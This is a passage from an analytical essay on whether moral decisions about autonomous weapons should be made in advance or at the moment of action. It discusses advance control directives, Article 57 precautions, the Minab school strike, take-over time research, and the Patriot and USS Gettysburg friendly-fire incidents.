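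Santoro also thinks early decisions can preserve responsibility. Military law already treats honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing differently, and he would apply the same distinctions to the engineers who design a system and the officials who buy it.

He reports no measurements of how stress affects the balance between the two errors, but other researchers have looked for this effect. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024) put 79 male US soldiers in a virtual environment where figures in camouflage walked towards them. The soldiers had to shoot enemies and let friends pass. The researchers blended the two camouflage patterns so that some figures were very hard to classify. Each mistake brought an electric shock from a belt around the torso in one session and only a vibration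 in the other.

The threat of shock affected how soon soldiers decided and how confident they were, but not how well they told friend from enemy or how readily they shot when in doubt. Earlier experiments that Cantelon and colleagues cite found that people under threat of shock hit more enemies but also shot more friends, which is the kind of shift that worries Santoro. The stress in the newer experiment may have been too mild to matter, since it raised physical arousal but did not affect the stress hormone response or how soldiers reported feeling. A meta-analysis cited in *Target size, self-efficacy, and stress as determinants of precision* found that pressure cut shooting accuracy by 14.8% and made wrong decisions slightly more likely. So stress can impair performance, but it is less certain that it changes which errors people prefer to risk.

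### What an error rate leaves open

Suppose a ministry sets the error rates, as Santoro wants, and, to use invented numbers, the system flags 90% of the vans that carry explosives and 5% of the harmless ones. In a district where 10 out of 1,000 white vans carry explosives, it will flag 9 dangerous vans and about 50 harmless ones, so a flagged van has about a 15% chance of being dangerous. In a district where 200 out of 1,000 carry explosives, it will flag 180 dangerous vans and 40 harmless ones, so the chance is about 82%. Even with the same error rates, the chance that a flagged van is dangerous depends heavily on how many vans in the district carry explosives.

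The ministry could instead decide how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that this van is dangerous, W the harm of a wrongful attack and M the harm of missing a threat. Attacking then has an expected harm of (1 − p)W, and holding fire has an expected harm of pM. Attacking does less expected harm only if

p > W / (W + M).

If a wrongful attack counts as three times as bad as a missed threat, p has to be above 75%. A flagged van in the second district passes this test and one in the first district doesn't. (Passing wouldn't make the attack lawful, since distinction is a duty and not just one cost among others.)

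Santoro makes a good case for setting W and M in advance. Two operators on the same street shouldn't value civilian lives differently because one of them slept badly. But p depends on the particular van, the street and the day. A machine may estimate it better than a person can, but only if it has current information about the area and the cues still mean what they meant in the training data. A policy written in advance can't provide that information or establish that the cues still hold.

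This also weakens his reply about new situations. A tested error rate holds for cases like those in the test. In a really new situation, nobody knows the system's error rate, so the designers may no longer get the balance they chose. A person might do no better, but might at least notice a decisive fact that no designer thought of, such as a wedding party climbing out of the van. Santoro's argument addresses an operator who has no more information than the system, and it is much weaker when the operator has more.

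His monitors would not close this gap either, because a drift in the pattern of engagements becomes visible only after several have taken place, which is too late for the people in the first few vans.

Choosing W and M in advance is harder than it sounds. *Unreliable Protection* (2020), an experiment co-authored by Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, tested how experts judge the number of civilian deaths permissible in an attack on a military target. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the participants included 289 academic experts from 11 countries and 234 military officers. *Unreliable Protection* reports that experts and officers, unlike laypeople, responded well to the factors that ought to matter. But *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical article about the findings, says that experts did not reach reasonable agreement on the numbers and casts doubt on their ability to offer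 practical guidance.

This disagreement supports part of Santoro's case, because without a common policy, civilians' safety would depend on which officer was in charge. But a common policy would apply one side of an unresolved dispute to every van, and if that side is wrong, the system would repeat the mistake each time.

### Devitt's advance control directives

An error rate does not specify what a machine should do in particular circumstances. Devitt's more ambitious proposal is for people to work through those circumstances beforehand and write down what the machine may do in each. She calls this document an advance control directive and models it on the advance care directive, or living will, in which patients record which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Living wills emerged in the 1970s, when patients wanted a way to resist unwanted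 treatment near the end of life.

Suppose a navy wants to send an uncrewed vessel on a long surveillance mission during which it will often be out of contact. Under Devitt's proposal, a commander would first assemble a team of legal advisers, operational experts, engineers, decision scientists and simulation developers. The team would study what the vessel can and can't do and run it through simulated missions.

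The simulation wouldn't have to run at the speed of the real mission. People can't stay attentive through long stretches of empty ocean, so the team would speed up the voyage and watch the vessel's decisions one after another. For a very fast system, such as an automated cyber defence, they would slow the simulation enough to work through each decision and its probabilities. For a swarm, they could run many tests at high speed and then study the range of results. After each round they would adjust the limits and try again.

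The team also has to consider what the machine should leave undone. Devitt imagines an autonomous vessel coming near a stranded boat with Australian citizens on board. Should it help, even if this reveals its position? A crew would face that question when they saw the boat, but the team has to think of it while the vessel is still in port, or nobody will have decided it.

The commander then signs a directive, which might describe:

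- the system and its weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it is meant for
- the missions and limits that the commander authorises
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions, including those the manufacturer designed
- safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment, and what the system must record

The directive would cover a specified period in which people can't intervene. During that period the vessel would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, follow the course of action set for the closest one, and keep a record for people to review afterwards. Devitt thinks more senior commanders should understand the directives of the systems under them and accept ultimate responsibility for using them.

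For weapons that select their own targets, she argues only that if a state can justify using one in a particular case, it should set out the justification in a directive. She doesn't claim that a directive can make any weapon acceptable. Her less controversial examples are robots that look for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and cyber defences. She leaves the directive's legal form to others.

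A directive goes further than an error rate, because people have at least thought about particular kinds of situation. But the white van problem remains in another form, because the vessel still has to recognise which situation it is in. If the directive says to help boats in distress, the software has to tell a boat in distress from a fishing boat with its engine off, or from an enemy boat pretending to be in trouble.

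### What living wills suggest

Devitt acknowledges that the record of living wills in medicine isn't encouraging. They have been of some use, for example to patients with dementia and to elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. But she cites a 2020 article by Morrison for "a wealth of evidence" that they aren't linked to important outcomes. Decisions near the end of life are complicated and change quickly with the patient's condition. It is very hard to have conversations deep enough to cover the combinations of illness, prognosis and treatment that may arise.

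Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a person, can be restricted to a few functions, and that planning for those may be feasible. She adds that it won't depart from the actions people authorised. The first part of the reply is stronger, because a vessel that may only observe and report needs a much shorter directive than one that may attack. The second part doesn't address the difficulty she has just described, which is that the instructions stop fitting the situation. A machine that keeps following them after that makes matters worse.

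Living wills also have advantages that a military directive would lack. Relatives and doctors can consider what the patient would have meant, which adds realtime human judgement to the prior instructions. Even with that help, the instructions often disappoint. A machine out of contact can't consult anyone about what its instructions mean. An enemy can also adapt to a directive, whereas a disease can't adapt to a living will. For example, an enemy who learns that a vessel helps boats in distress can use such a boat as bait.

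A living will also has moral authority because patients are deciding about their own bodies. Devitt considers the objection that commanders, unlike patients, don't put themselves at risk, and answers that commanders risk legal responsibility and lasting psychological harm. Those risks give commanders a reason to take care, but they don't give them the kind of authority a patient has, because the people most at risk from an armed system never agreed to the directive.

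The analogy with living wills is more useful as a guide to how people should reach the decision. A patient's signature alone doesn't make a living will valid. Missing or misleading information can undermine the will, and one that follows repeated conversations with medical experts carries more legal weight than one that follows a single conversation. Devitt would hold commanders to the same standard. If someone gave a commander only part of the relevant information to get a signature, the commander would not have decided freely enough to be morally responsible for the decision.

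### Time available and time used

The argument for deciding in advance assumes that people use the available time to deliberate. A planning staff with three weeks could spend most of them on fuel and spare parts. Devitt notes that it is hard to motivate people to reason slowly even without time pressure, and she worries that serious decisions could become a box-ticking ritual. Her own proposal could encourage this, because she expects armed forces to build up a library of directives and update them as they gather new data. The library would save a lot of work, but it would also make it easy to reissue an old directive without reconsidering it.

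Realistic scenarios are one remedy, because they present people with problems they wouldn't have thought of at a desk. Devitt describes software for war games that feeds players inaccurate sensor readings and delays or corrupts their messages, so that subordinates carry out orders that no longer match what the commander wanted. A team that saw its own directive fail this way would have a reason to rewrite it.

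Live exercises can reveal behaviour that no plan would mention. Thompson and colleagues describe a Canadian course for unarmed United Nations observers, in which reservists played militia members who were abusing civilians. The trainees didn't know that the researchers were interested in their moral choices. When the militia leader was angry, trainees tried harder to calm the situation, but the researchers also rated their behaviour as condescending, insulting or threatening more often. It is less clear whether such exercises improve later decisions. Thompson and colleagues say that research on scenario-based ethics training is scarce, though one study found that soldiers reported less unethical behaviour after mid-deployment training.

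Disagreement within the team matters too. In the experiment about fleeing civilians, a team of officers would mostly have agreed to keep the gate shut, and might never have learned that about half of civilians would open it. This suggests that a team drawn from one profession can agree without having heard the main objection, though it doesn't show that the officers were wrong. Somebody should be assigned to argue the other side, with enough authority to delay the signature. The Japanese students' answers changed more after group discussion than after deliberation alone, so other people's arguments can apparently change answers more than extra time does, although we can't tell from the experiment whether the later answers were better.

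Finally, the team should record its reasons along with its rules. Australia already requires an auditable trail of decisions about the use of force, which helps investigators afterwards. Recorded reasons can also help while the directive is still in effect. Suppose the directive keeps a system away from a certain road on weekday mornings because children walk to school there. If that reason is on record, an officer who hears that the school has started Saturday classes will know that the rule has to change.

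## Context information and the argument for deciding at the moment of action

The officer who hears about the Saturday classes can change the rule only if the news arrives before the machine reaches the road. People who favour late decisions argue that this problem is general, because small changes in a situation can reverse the right decision and are harder to predict further in advance. They conclude that people should make moral decisions as close to the action as they can.

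Van Diggelen and colleagues accept both premises but not the conclusion. They write that a small change of context can greatly alter the moral assessment of a military action. Relevant factors include whether the action is offensive or defensive, whether it is lethal, whether civilians are present and what tactics the enemy uses. They also propose to measure whether people can make the moral decisions a mission requires. They would check whether people in realtime control get enough information from their equipment, and whether people in prior control can predict the moral context accurately enough. Some facts are much harder to predict than others, even within one firefight.

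### What soldiers can know about an apartment building

The apartment building in the colonel's example from Afghanistan may hold families who live there, civilians the Taliban have taken captive, people sheltering from the war, or nobody. If it is empty, an air strike on the fighters on its roof might need little justification. If three families are inside, the expected harm could well be excessive. If those families are captives, a warning to leave won't help them.

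People can learn the relevant facts at very different times:

| Fact | Why it matters | When people could know it |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of building it is and how many flats it has | Limits how many people could be inside | Weeks ahead, from maps or a patrol |
| Which weapons and escape routes the soldiers have | Determines whether approaching or withdrawing is realistic | Before the patrol, though the fighting may change it |
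| Who is inside now | Can make an air strike excessive | On the day at the earliest, and perhaps not even then |
| Whether those inside are free to leave | A warning is useful only if they are | Perhaps only after contact with somebody inside |
| Whether the fighters are still shooting | The reason to attack may disappear | From one moment to the next |
| What the fighters will do if the soldiers withdraw | Determines what withdrawal would cost | Only afterwards |

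A planner working a week ahead could find out about the building and the patrol's weapons, but could only guess who would be at home and would be unlikely to predict that fighters would choose this particular roof. The soldiers on the spot know much more, including that they are under fire, but they may not know who is inside either. They also have to forecast what will happen if they withdraw, although deciding late means they don't have to forecast as far ahead.

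New information can also be false. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that an enemy may use human shields, hide fighters in hospitals or places of worship, and spread manipulated videos. Suppose that five minutes before an air strike, the soldiers receive a video of residents leaving the building. The video is recent, but they have no time to check whether it is genuine. Planners with a day to check it could have looked for a second source.

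### Three gaps in advance knowledge

People who decide in advance can lack knowledge in three ways. They may know that a fact matters but not what it will turn out to be. They may fail to anticipate a circumstance. Or they may miss a fact that is already true because no sensor or database has recorded it. The harm from a longer lead time differs in each case.

When people know which fact matters, they can write a conditional rule. The commander in the tank mission can't know where the tanks will be in twenty minutes, but can order the drones to attack only if the tanks are still outside the village. The drones check the location when they arrive, so the lead time does little harm if their sensors can detect where the village ends. Without such a rule, the commander has to guess, and the guess gets less reliable as the lead time grows. How quickly this happens depends on how fast the fact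 can change. A building's use may change over years, the people in it change by the hour, and a gunman on a roof can move in seconds.

Nobody can write a specific rule for an unforeseen circumstance, and such circumstances become more likely as the time between decision and action grows. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* acknowledges this limit on prior control, although it generally views decisions that commanders make beforehand favorably. It argues that commanders rarely know fully how an environment will change, and that no amount of testing can predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts.

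Limits on area and time reduce the risk of surprises, since an order that expires after an hour leaves less room for them than one that stays in force for a week. Commanders can also add an instruction to hold fire if anything unexpected happens, but then the software has to recognise what is unexpected, and such a broad standard leaves more judgement to the machine than a narrow rule does. A person who is watching may notice a wedding party climbing out of a van without having expected one. This ability to notice the unexpected is probably the best reason for keeping a person in realtime control.

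The need for facts that no sensor or database records is a weaker reason for deciding late. Whether the families in the apartment building are captives may be common knowledge in the street, but a camera drone can't detect it. An operator who decides ten seconds before the strike, with only the drone's picture, knows no more about this than a planner did the day before. Somebody has to ask the neighbours or send a patrol to find out, so a longer lead time can help if people use it to investigate. Soldiers at the door may also learn the truth at the last moment, but they learn it because they are there, and an operator watching remotely would not learn it just by deciding equally late.

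### Strikes on outdated target data

Two American strikes on fixed buildings show how outdated records can mislead even people who decide shortly before an attack. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States reportedly relied on an outdated map, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. That July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms procurement office but had used an unsuitable method to locate it. The databases that should have exposed the mistake didn't have the correct location for the embassy, which had moved a few years earlier. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead.

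The crew that flew the bomber over Belgrade and released its satellite-guided bombs was, in a sense, at the scene. But they were working from coordinates and probably could not tell from the air whose building stood there. No sensor or database available to them recorded the embassy's address.

The more recent strike was much deadlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab while classes were in session. In March, Just Security reported three missiles and at least 165 deaths. Later accounts of the Pentagon's internal investigation, including Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, report two missiles and more than 150 deaths, 123 of them children.

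The school building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the base was a lawful target. Between 2013 and 2016 the building became a school, with a fence between it and the base, three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website and had posted dozens of photos of its pupils. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to US forces, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly prepared the strike from that listing without checking it against current images.

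At least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main target database, according to officials quoted in Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Staff reviewed the building again in later years but still did not update the database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that, before the strike, the military bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

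If these accounts are right, the problem at Minab was mostly outdated information about how a building was used. Targeting officers know that buildings change use, so a conditional rule could have covered this, for example by allowing a strike only after someone had confirmed the building's use from recent images. The warnings came close to being such a rule, but people overrode them.

A long lead time was not necessarily the problem, because the information behind a decision can be much older than the decision itself. A July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) to Defense Secretary Hegseth describes preselected lists of targets. Specialists may designate a target years before anyone plans to attack it, and may not look at it again until a strike is under consideration, according to a former defence official in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame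 Iran for Deadly School Strike*. A commander could therefore approve a target an hour before launch using an entry that is ten years old.

This weakens the simple version of the argument for late decisions, since deciding later helps only if somebody also rechecks the information about the target. Adding people to the chain doesn't help by itself either. US doctrine has a military lawyer check targets at each level of command, but Just Security points out that a lawyer who worked from the same outdated classification would not have found the error.

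The Minab strike also gives some support to the opposite argument, that people need time to deliberate beforehand. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming opening assault, with a thousand targets in a day, left staff less time to finalise the target list. With another week, someone might have checked the school's website. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which recounts Bloomberg's investigation, reports that the Pentagon had also cut the teams who map civilian surroundings and propose less harmful options, and that nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

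AI's part in the strike is less clear than many headlines suggest. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff process possible targets. It reportedly let staff do in minutes much of the preparation that used to take hours. Unnamed officials say some personnel relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence, which it did not do in this case. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school as a target. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data, and has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

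Information about Maven's role comes from press interviews, because the Pentagon had not published its findings as of October 2026. Officials described the investigation as nearly complete, but advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

### Article 57 and the duty to call off an attack

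International law also gives a reason to decide late. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Forces must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. They must also take constant care to spare civilians. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Just Security treats these duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined it.

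Another article of the Protocol requires a military target to offer a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", so a building's past use is not enough. Forces must presume that a normally civilian place, such as a school, is not in military use if there is doubt. That presumption works as a conditional rule, but it could have had little effect at Minab if nobody in the chain had any doubt.

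Which precautions are feasible depends on the time and resources available. Troops under fire can't investigate an apartment building as thoroughly as a planning staff can investigate a naval base. The building at Minab was a fixed target, and public satellite images showed the change. Just Security finds years-old data about such a target hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise concludes that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

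Whether the duty to cancel requires a person to watch the attack as it happens is less certain, because the text allows two readings.

On the demanding reading of the duty to cancel an attack, a force must keep someone in a position to notice a mistake and stop the attack. A mistake can become apparent only if someone is there to notice it, and the duty of constant care continues during the attack. Without this requirement, a force could escape the duty to cancel by not looking. Just Security's discussion of Minab tends to support this reading. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. If the later missiles followed a fixed programme without human reassessment, the discussion treats that as a serious legal concern in its own right.

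On the permissive reading, the duty to cancel begins only once the mistake is apparent, and the article doesn't explicitly require a person to watch for it. Unlike the clause on verification, the clause on cancelling doesn't specify whom it binds. Artillery crews can't recall a shell, but few lawyers think this makes artillery unlawful. A machine might even carry out the duty by following a conditional rule, such as breaking off the attack if its camera detects a hospital marking.

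The wording fits the permissive reading better. Even on that reading, Article 57 requires forces to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons. The situation will usually change little in the minute or so that a shell is in the air, but it can change much more while a drone searches for targets all afternoon. A commander who could have used a drone with a working link and an operator would need a good reason to choose one that nobody could call back. On this view, the law would require more supervision the longer a weapon operates and the faster the relevant facts change, as long as supervision is feasible.

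*Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* also takes a middle position on what operators contribute, though it isn't about Article 57. It says operators have to end an engagement when it risks breaking the law, which designers and commanders can't do for them. But it treats operators as the last of several safeguards, and argues that a commander's limits on a mission can do more than a last-minute intervention.

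Legal opinion is also divided on how serious a breach the Minab strike was. Just Security argued in March that an error stemming from an old database would fall well short of the intent needed for a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court. It called a US military charge of dereliction of duty more realistic, since that charge can rest on negligence. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. The White House rejected the mission's report.

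### The chance not to kill

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus offers a reason for deciding late that would hold even if planners could foresee every fact. In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), he argues that a person who is about to fire can still choose not to, even when the attack would be lawful and the orders are clear. The person might feel pity or be unwilling to kill this particular human being. An autonomous weapon will attack if its sensors match a target to its programmed description. The people who programmed it could have refrained earlier, but they were deciding about a description rather than a person in front of them. Leveringhaus thinks this chance to refrain is worth protecting even if the machine makes fewer mistakes.

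Robert Graves describes such a moment in *Good-Bye to All That*, his memoir of the First World War. Through a telescopic sight he saw a German soldier taking a bath behind the lines. The man was a lawful target, but Graves disliked the idea of shooting someone naked. He handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man.

The story illustrates what Leveringhaus wants to protect, because no rule told Graves to hold back. Planners could write a rule against shooting bathers, but it would prescribe only that one act of mercy, and the next soldier might hesitate over a man reading a letter. The story also shows that the chance to refrain doesn't guarantee that anybody lives, since that depends on who happens to be holding the rifle.

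Van Diggelen and colleagues share part of this view. They hold that machines can't perform moral tasks as people do, because machines can't appreciate the emotional impact of a decision. They include emotion and intuition among the things a person can bring to a decision. They also suggest that control up to the last moment may help protect drone pilots, some of whom suffer emotionally after killing people from a great distance.

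Wood's objection that such demands would also condemn long-range artillery applies here too. Gun crews usually don't see the people they kill, and they can't show mercy to someone they don't know is there. Leveringhaus's argument is therefore easier to defend as a claim that something of value is lost, which armed forces should weigh against other things, than as a case for a ban.

A more direct reply is that a person who is free to spare someone can also kill out of panic or revenge. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine would not fear for its own survival or feel anger over a dead friend, so it could hold fire where a frightened soldier would shoot. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels. The survey relied on what soldiers admitted and covered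 mistreatment in general, so it doesn't show how often anger leads to unlawful killing. Still, it gives reason to doubt that people at the scene will mostly use their freedom to show mercy.

Armed forces can partly separate the two freedoms by deciding what the operator at the scene may do. If planners fix the permitted targets in advance and give the operator only the power to call an attack off, the operator can still show mercy but can't add a victim in anger. But an angry operator might still let through an attack that ought to stop, and a frightened one might call off an attack that other soldiers need to survive. A veto also doesn't address Leveringhaus's concern if the operator never properly sees the person being targeted.

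## What operators can do in realtime: speed, attention and reliance on machine advice

A veto is useful only if current information exists and reaches the operator in time for them to see what is wrong and act before the weapon hits. At Minab, current information existed but never reached the officers who prepared the strike. In other cases, operators have had a few seconds of information on a screen and have trusted the machine's reading of it. How hard these conditions are to meet depends on the operator's task.

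### Steering, approving, vetoing and monitoring

Operators can exercise realtime control by steering the machine, by approving each attack, by vetoing attacks within a time limit, or by watching for signs that the whole system is malfunctioning. Santoro would limit operators to the last of these.

| Form | Time the operator has | Attention it takes | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
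| Steering | A second or so for each correction | Almost all of it, on one machine | The machine loses its guidance |
| Approving each attack | As long as the target stays within reach | Full attention for each proposal, less in between | No attack |
| Vetoing within a time limit | The length of the countdown | Readiness whenever a countdown starts | The attack goes ahead |
| Monitoring for malfunction | Minutes or hours, until a pattern emerges | Little at any moment, but for a long time | The system continues, faults included |

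The last column matters most when time is short. Suppose a system proposes 100 attacks and the operator can check only 60 in time. If each attack needs approval, the other 40 don't happen, and some real threats to the operator's own side get through. If the operator has only a veto, the other 40 go ahead, including any aimed at the wrong people. An operator who keeps missing real threats may also start approving proposals unread, and then requiring approval no longer protects people from mistaken attacks.

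Supervising several machines at once makes this worse. If ten drones propose attacks at the same moment and one operator needs ten seconds to check each proposal, the last one waits a minute and a half before the operator looks at it. Anduril's arrangement of one operator for a team of drones works only if the targets don't all appear at once.

### The five-second proposal

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wants US law to guarantee operators at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She makes this proposal in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*.

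Her example is an intelligence officer on a destroyer. A targeting system reports with 94% confidence that a fast attack boat is closing on the carrier group. The officer has time to read the number, but not to ask what accounts for the other 6% or whether the boat really sent the radio signal that the software matched to it. The officer authorises the strike, and the system logs her approval.

Five seconds would be the default, though commanders could waive it. It wouldn't apply to defences such as Trophy, which protects vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

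ARI takes the figure mainly from research on automated cars, because there is little comparable research on weapons. In a typical experiment, a driver who has been reading or playing a game has to take back control. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal situation awareness. Their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds, and after that more time adds little.

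*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments and found that drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to respond when taking back control from automated driving. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added about 1.3 seconds, and drivers who had already practised a takeover in the same experiment responded about one second faster. These times measure only how long drivers took to make their first action, such as steering or braking, and a driver can brake without knowing what is in the next lane.

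*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) tested what drivers know by showing 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road. Their count of the cars stopped improving at about 7 seconds, which matches ARI's upper figure. But they got better at placing the cars up to about 12 seconds, and their judgement of the cars' relative speeds was still improving at 20. The officer on the destroyer would need to know the boat's relative speed to judge for herself whether it is closing.

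The three-second figure may come from the same work, and if so, it rests on little evidence. In a pilot study, seven people watched clips and pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over. Twelve seconds was generally enough, and three was the minimum. The study measured how soon people felt ready, which is different from how soon they understood the situation.

*Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), a later experiment, provides better support. After each driving clip, 32 people chose between swerving left, swerving right, braking and leaving the car alone. They chose poorly after one-second clips. When there was a hazard and the clip lasted between three and nine seconds, they chose correctly 75 to 80% of the time, and the longer clips gave them little advantage. The researchers suggest that this was because the cars blocking an escape route became a problem only at the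 end of the clip. More time to look doesn't help much if the decisive fact appears in the last second, and people want realtime control so that they can respond to facts like this.

Other results suggest that five seconds is too short for anything subtle. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, describes an experiment in which drivers played a game on a tablet until the car asked them to take over. Drivers given four seconds' warning looked at 29% of the latent hazards (places where danger might emerge but had not yet), and those given six seconds looked at 47%. A driver given five seconds would presumably miss more than half.

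Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warning times ranging from 5 to 15 seconds before a driver takes control. They argue against any fixed figure because the time people need depends on the person and the situation. Drivers may also mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

Average response times also don't show how long the slowest people take. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers took to resume control of a driverless car when nothing was urgent, in an experiment described in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). According to Claims Journal (2017), the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, and the researchers urged designers to allow for the full range, not just the typical driver.

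To explain why it doesn't demand a much longer delay, ARI also cites research on combat identification in which position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made people significantly worse at identifying others. But this research is about old data, so it doesn't apply to an operator who waits ten seconds in front of a display that keeps refreshing.

The driving studies give fair support to the claim that one or two seconds is too short, but very little to the claim that five is enough. ARI doesn't quite claim that five is enough, since it calls five seconds a minimum and expects longer periods where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous.

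Weapon operators may need longer than drivers. A driver has to work out where the other cars are, but the officer has to work out what the boat is, whether the software could be wrong about it and whether an attack would be lawful. The seven seconds drivers need to count cars is therefore weak evidence of how long the officer needs. However, an officer who has followed the boat for ten minutes knows far more about the situation than a driver who has just looked up from a game.

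### Attention when nothing happens, and when something does

The time limits above start when the machine prompts the operator for a decision. Monitoring is harder in a different way, because the operator has to notice that a decision is needed.

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals on long watches. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and Devitt expects it on long undersea missions.

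As a weapon becomes more reliable, monitoring it becomes more like watching Mackworth's clock for a rare signal. The monitor sees faults less often and so gets less practice at recognising them. Shorter watches help, but they require more people, and armed forces often buy autonomous systems to reduce the number of people they need.

Attention can also narrow when a threat appears. Lu, Happee and de Winter found that only 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror at the end of the one-second hazard clips, compared with 48% when there was no hazard. They connect this with the "weapon focus" effect, in which a witness to a crime looks at the gun and remembers little else. In longer clips, the hazard made little difference to people's overall awareness, so a few extra seconds may overcome this narrowing. But an operator with only a second or two is likely to stare at the supposed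 missile and miss evidence elsewhere on the screen that it is a friendly aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

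The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry findings on the Tornado in 2004. The battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and so would have threatened the crew. The crew queried the track with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a radio system that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They also lacked a wider picture of which aircraft were in the air, because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

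Accounts differ on how long the crew had. ARI says that less than ten seconds passed between detection and impact, and that the operator was in effect a witness. The British inquiry said that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It also thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

If the inquiry is right, decisions made beforehand mattered more than lack of time. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were based on types from around the world, and nobody had narrowed them to those Iraq was likely to fire. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice at recognising false alarms.

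The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view of the Patriot's performance in 2005. It said the system operated largely automatically, in a way designed for heavy missile attacks. But that war involved nine ballistic missile attacks and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. At that ratio, even a very low error rate can produce more false alarms than there are real missiles, as with Santoro's white vans.

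If the British figure is right, the crew already had far longer than five seconds, so a five-second minimum would have changed little. Viteznik uses the Tornado shootdown as a case for her proposal but concedes that it doesn't prove five seconds would have prevented it. The crew needed a source of information other than the classification they were supposed to be checking, and IFF and the wider air picture had both failed.

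### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Twenty-one years later, a cruiser's crew made a similar mistake with more people involved. On 22 December 2024, local time, the USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The cruiser fired on two American F/A-18s coming in to land on the carrier. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

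The crew of the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the ship's system labelled the two jets "unknown". The crew then mistook the first for an anti-ship cruise missile. The mistake was plausible because the Houthis had responded to that day's American strikes sooner than expected and had fired cruise missiles.

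Much of the equipment that should have corrected the mistake was working badly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the problems:

- IFF had been failing intermittently, and the people on watch didn't know that it wasn't working.
- Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had dropped out several times. According to Air Force Times, one of these outages lasted about three hours that evening.
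- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- A radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

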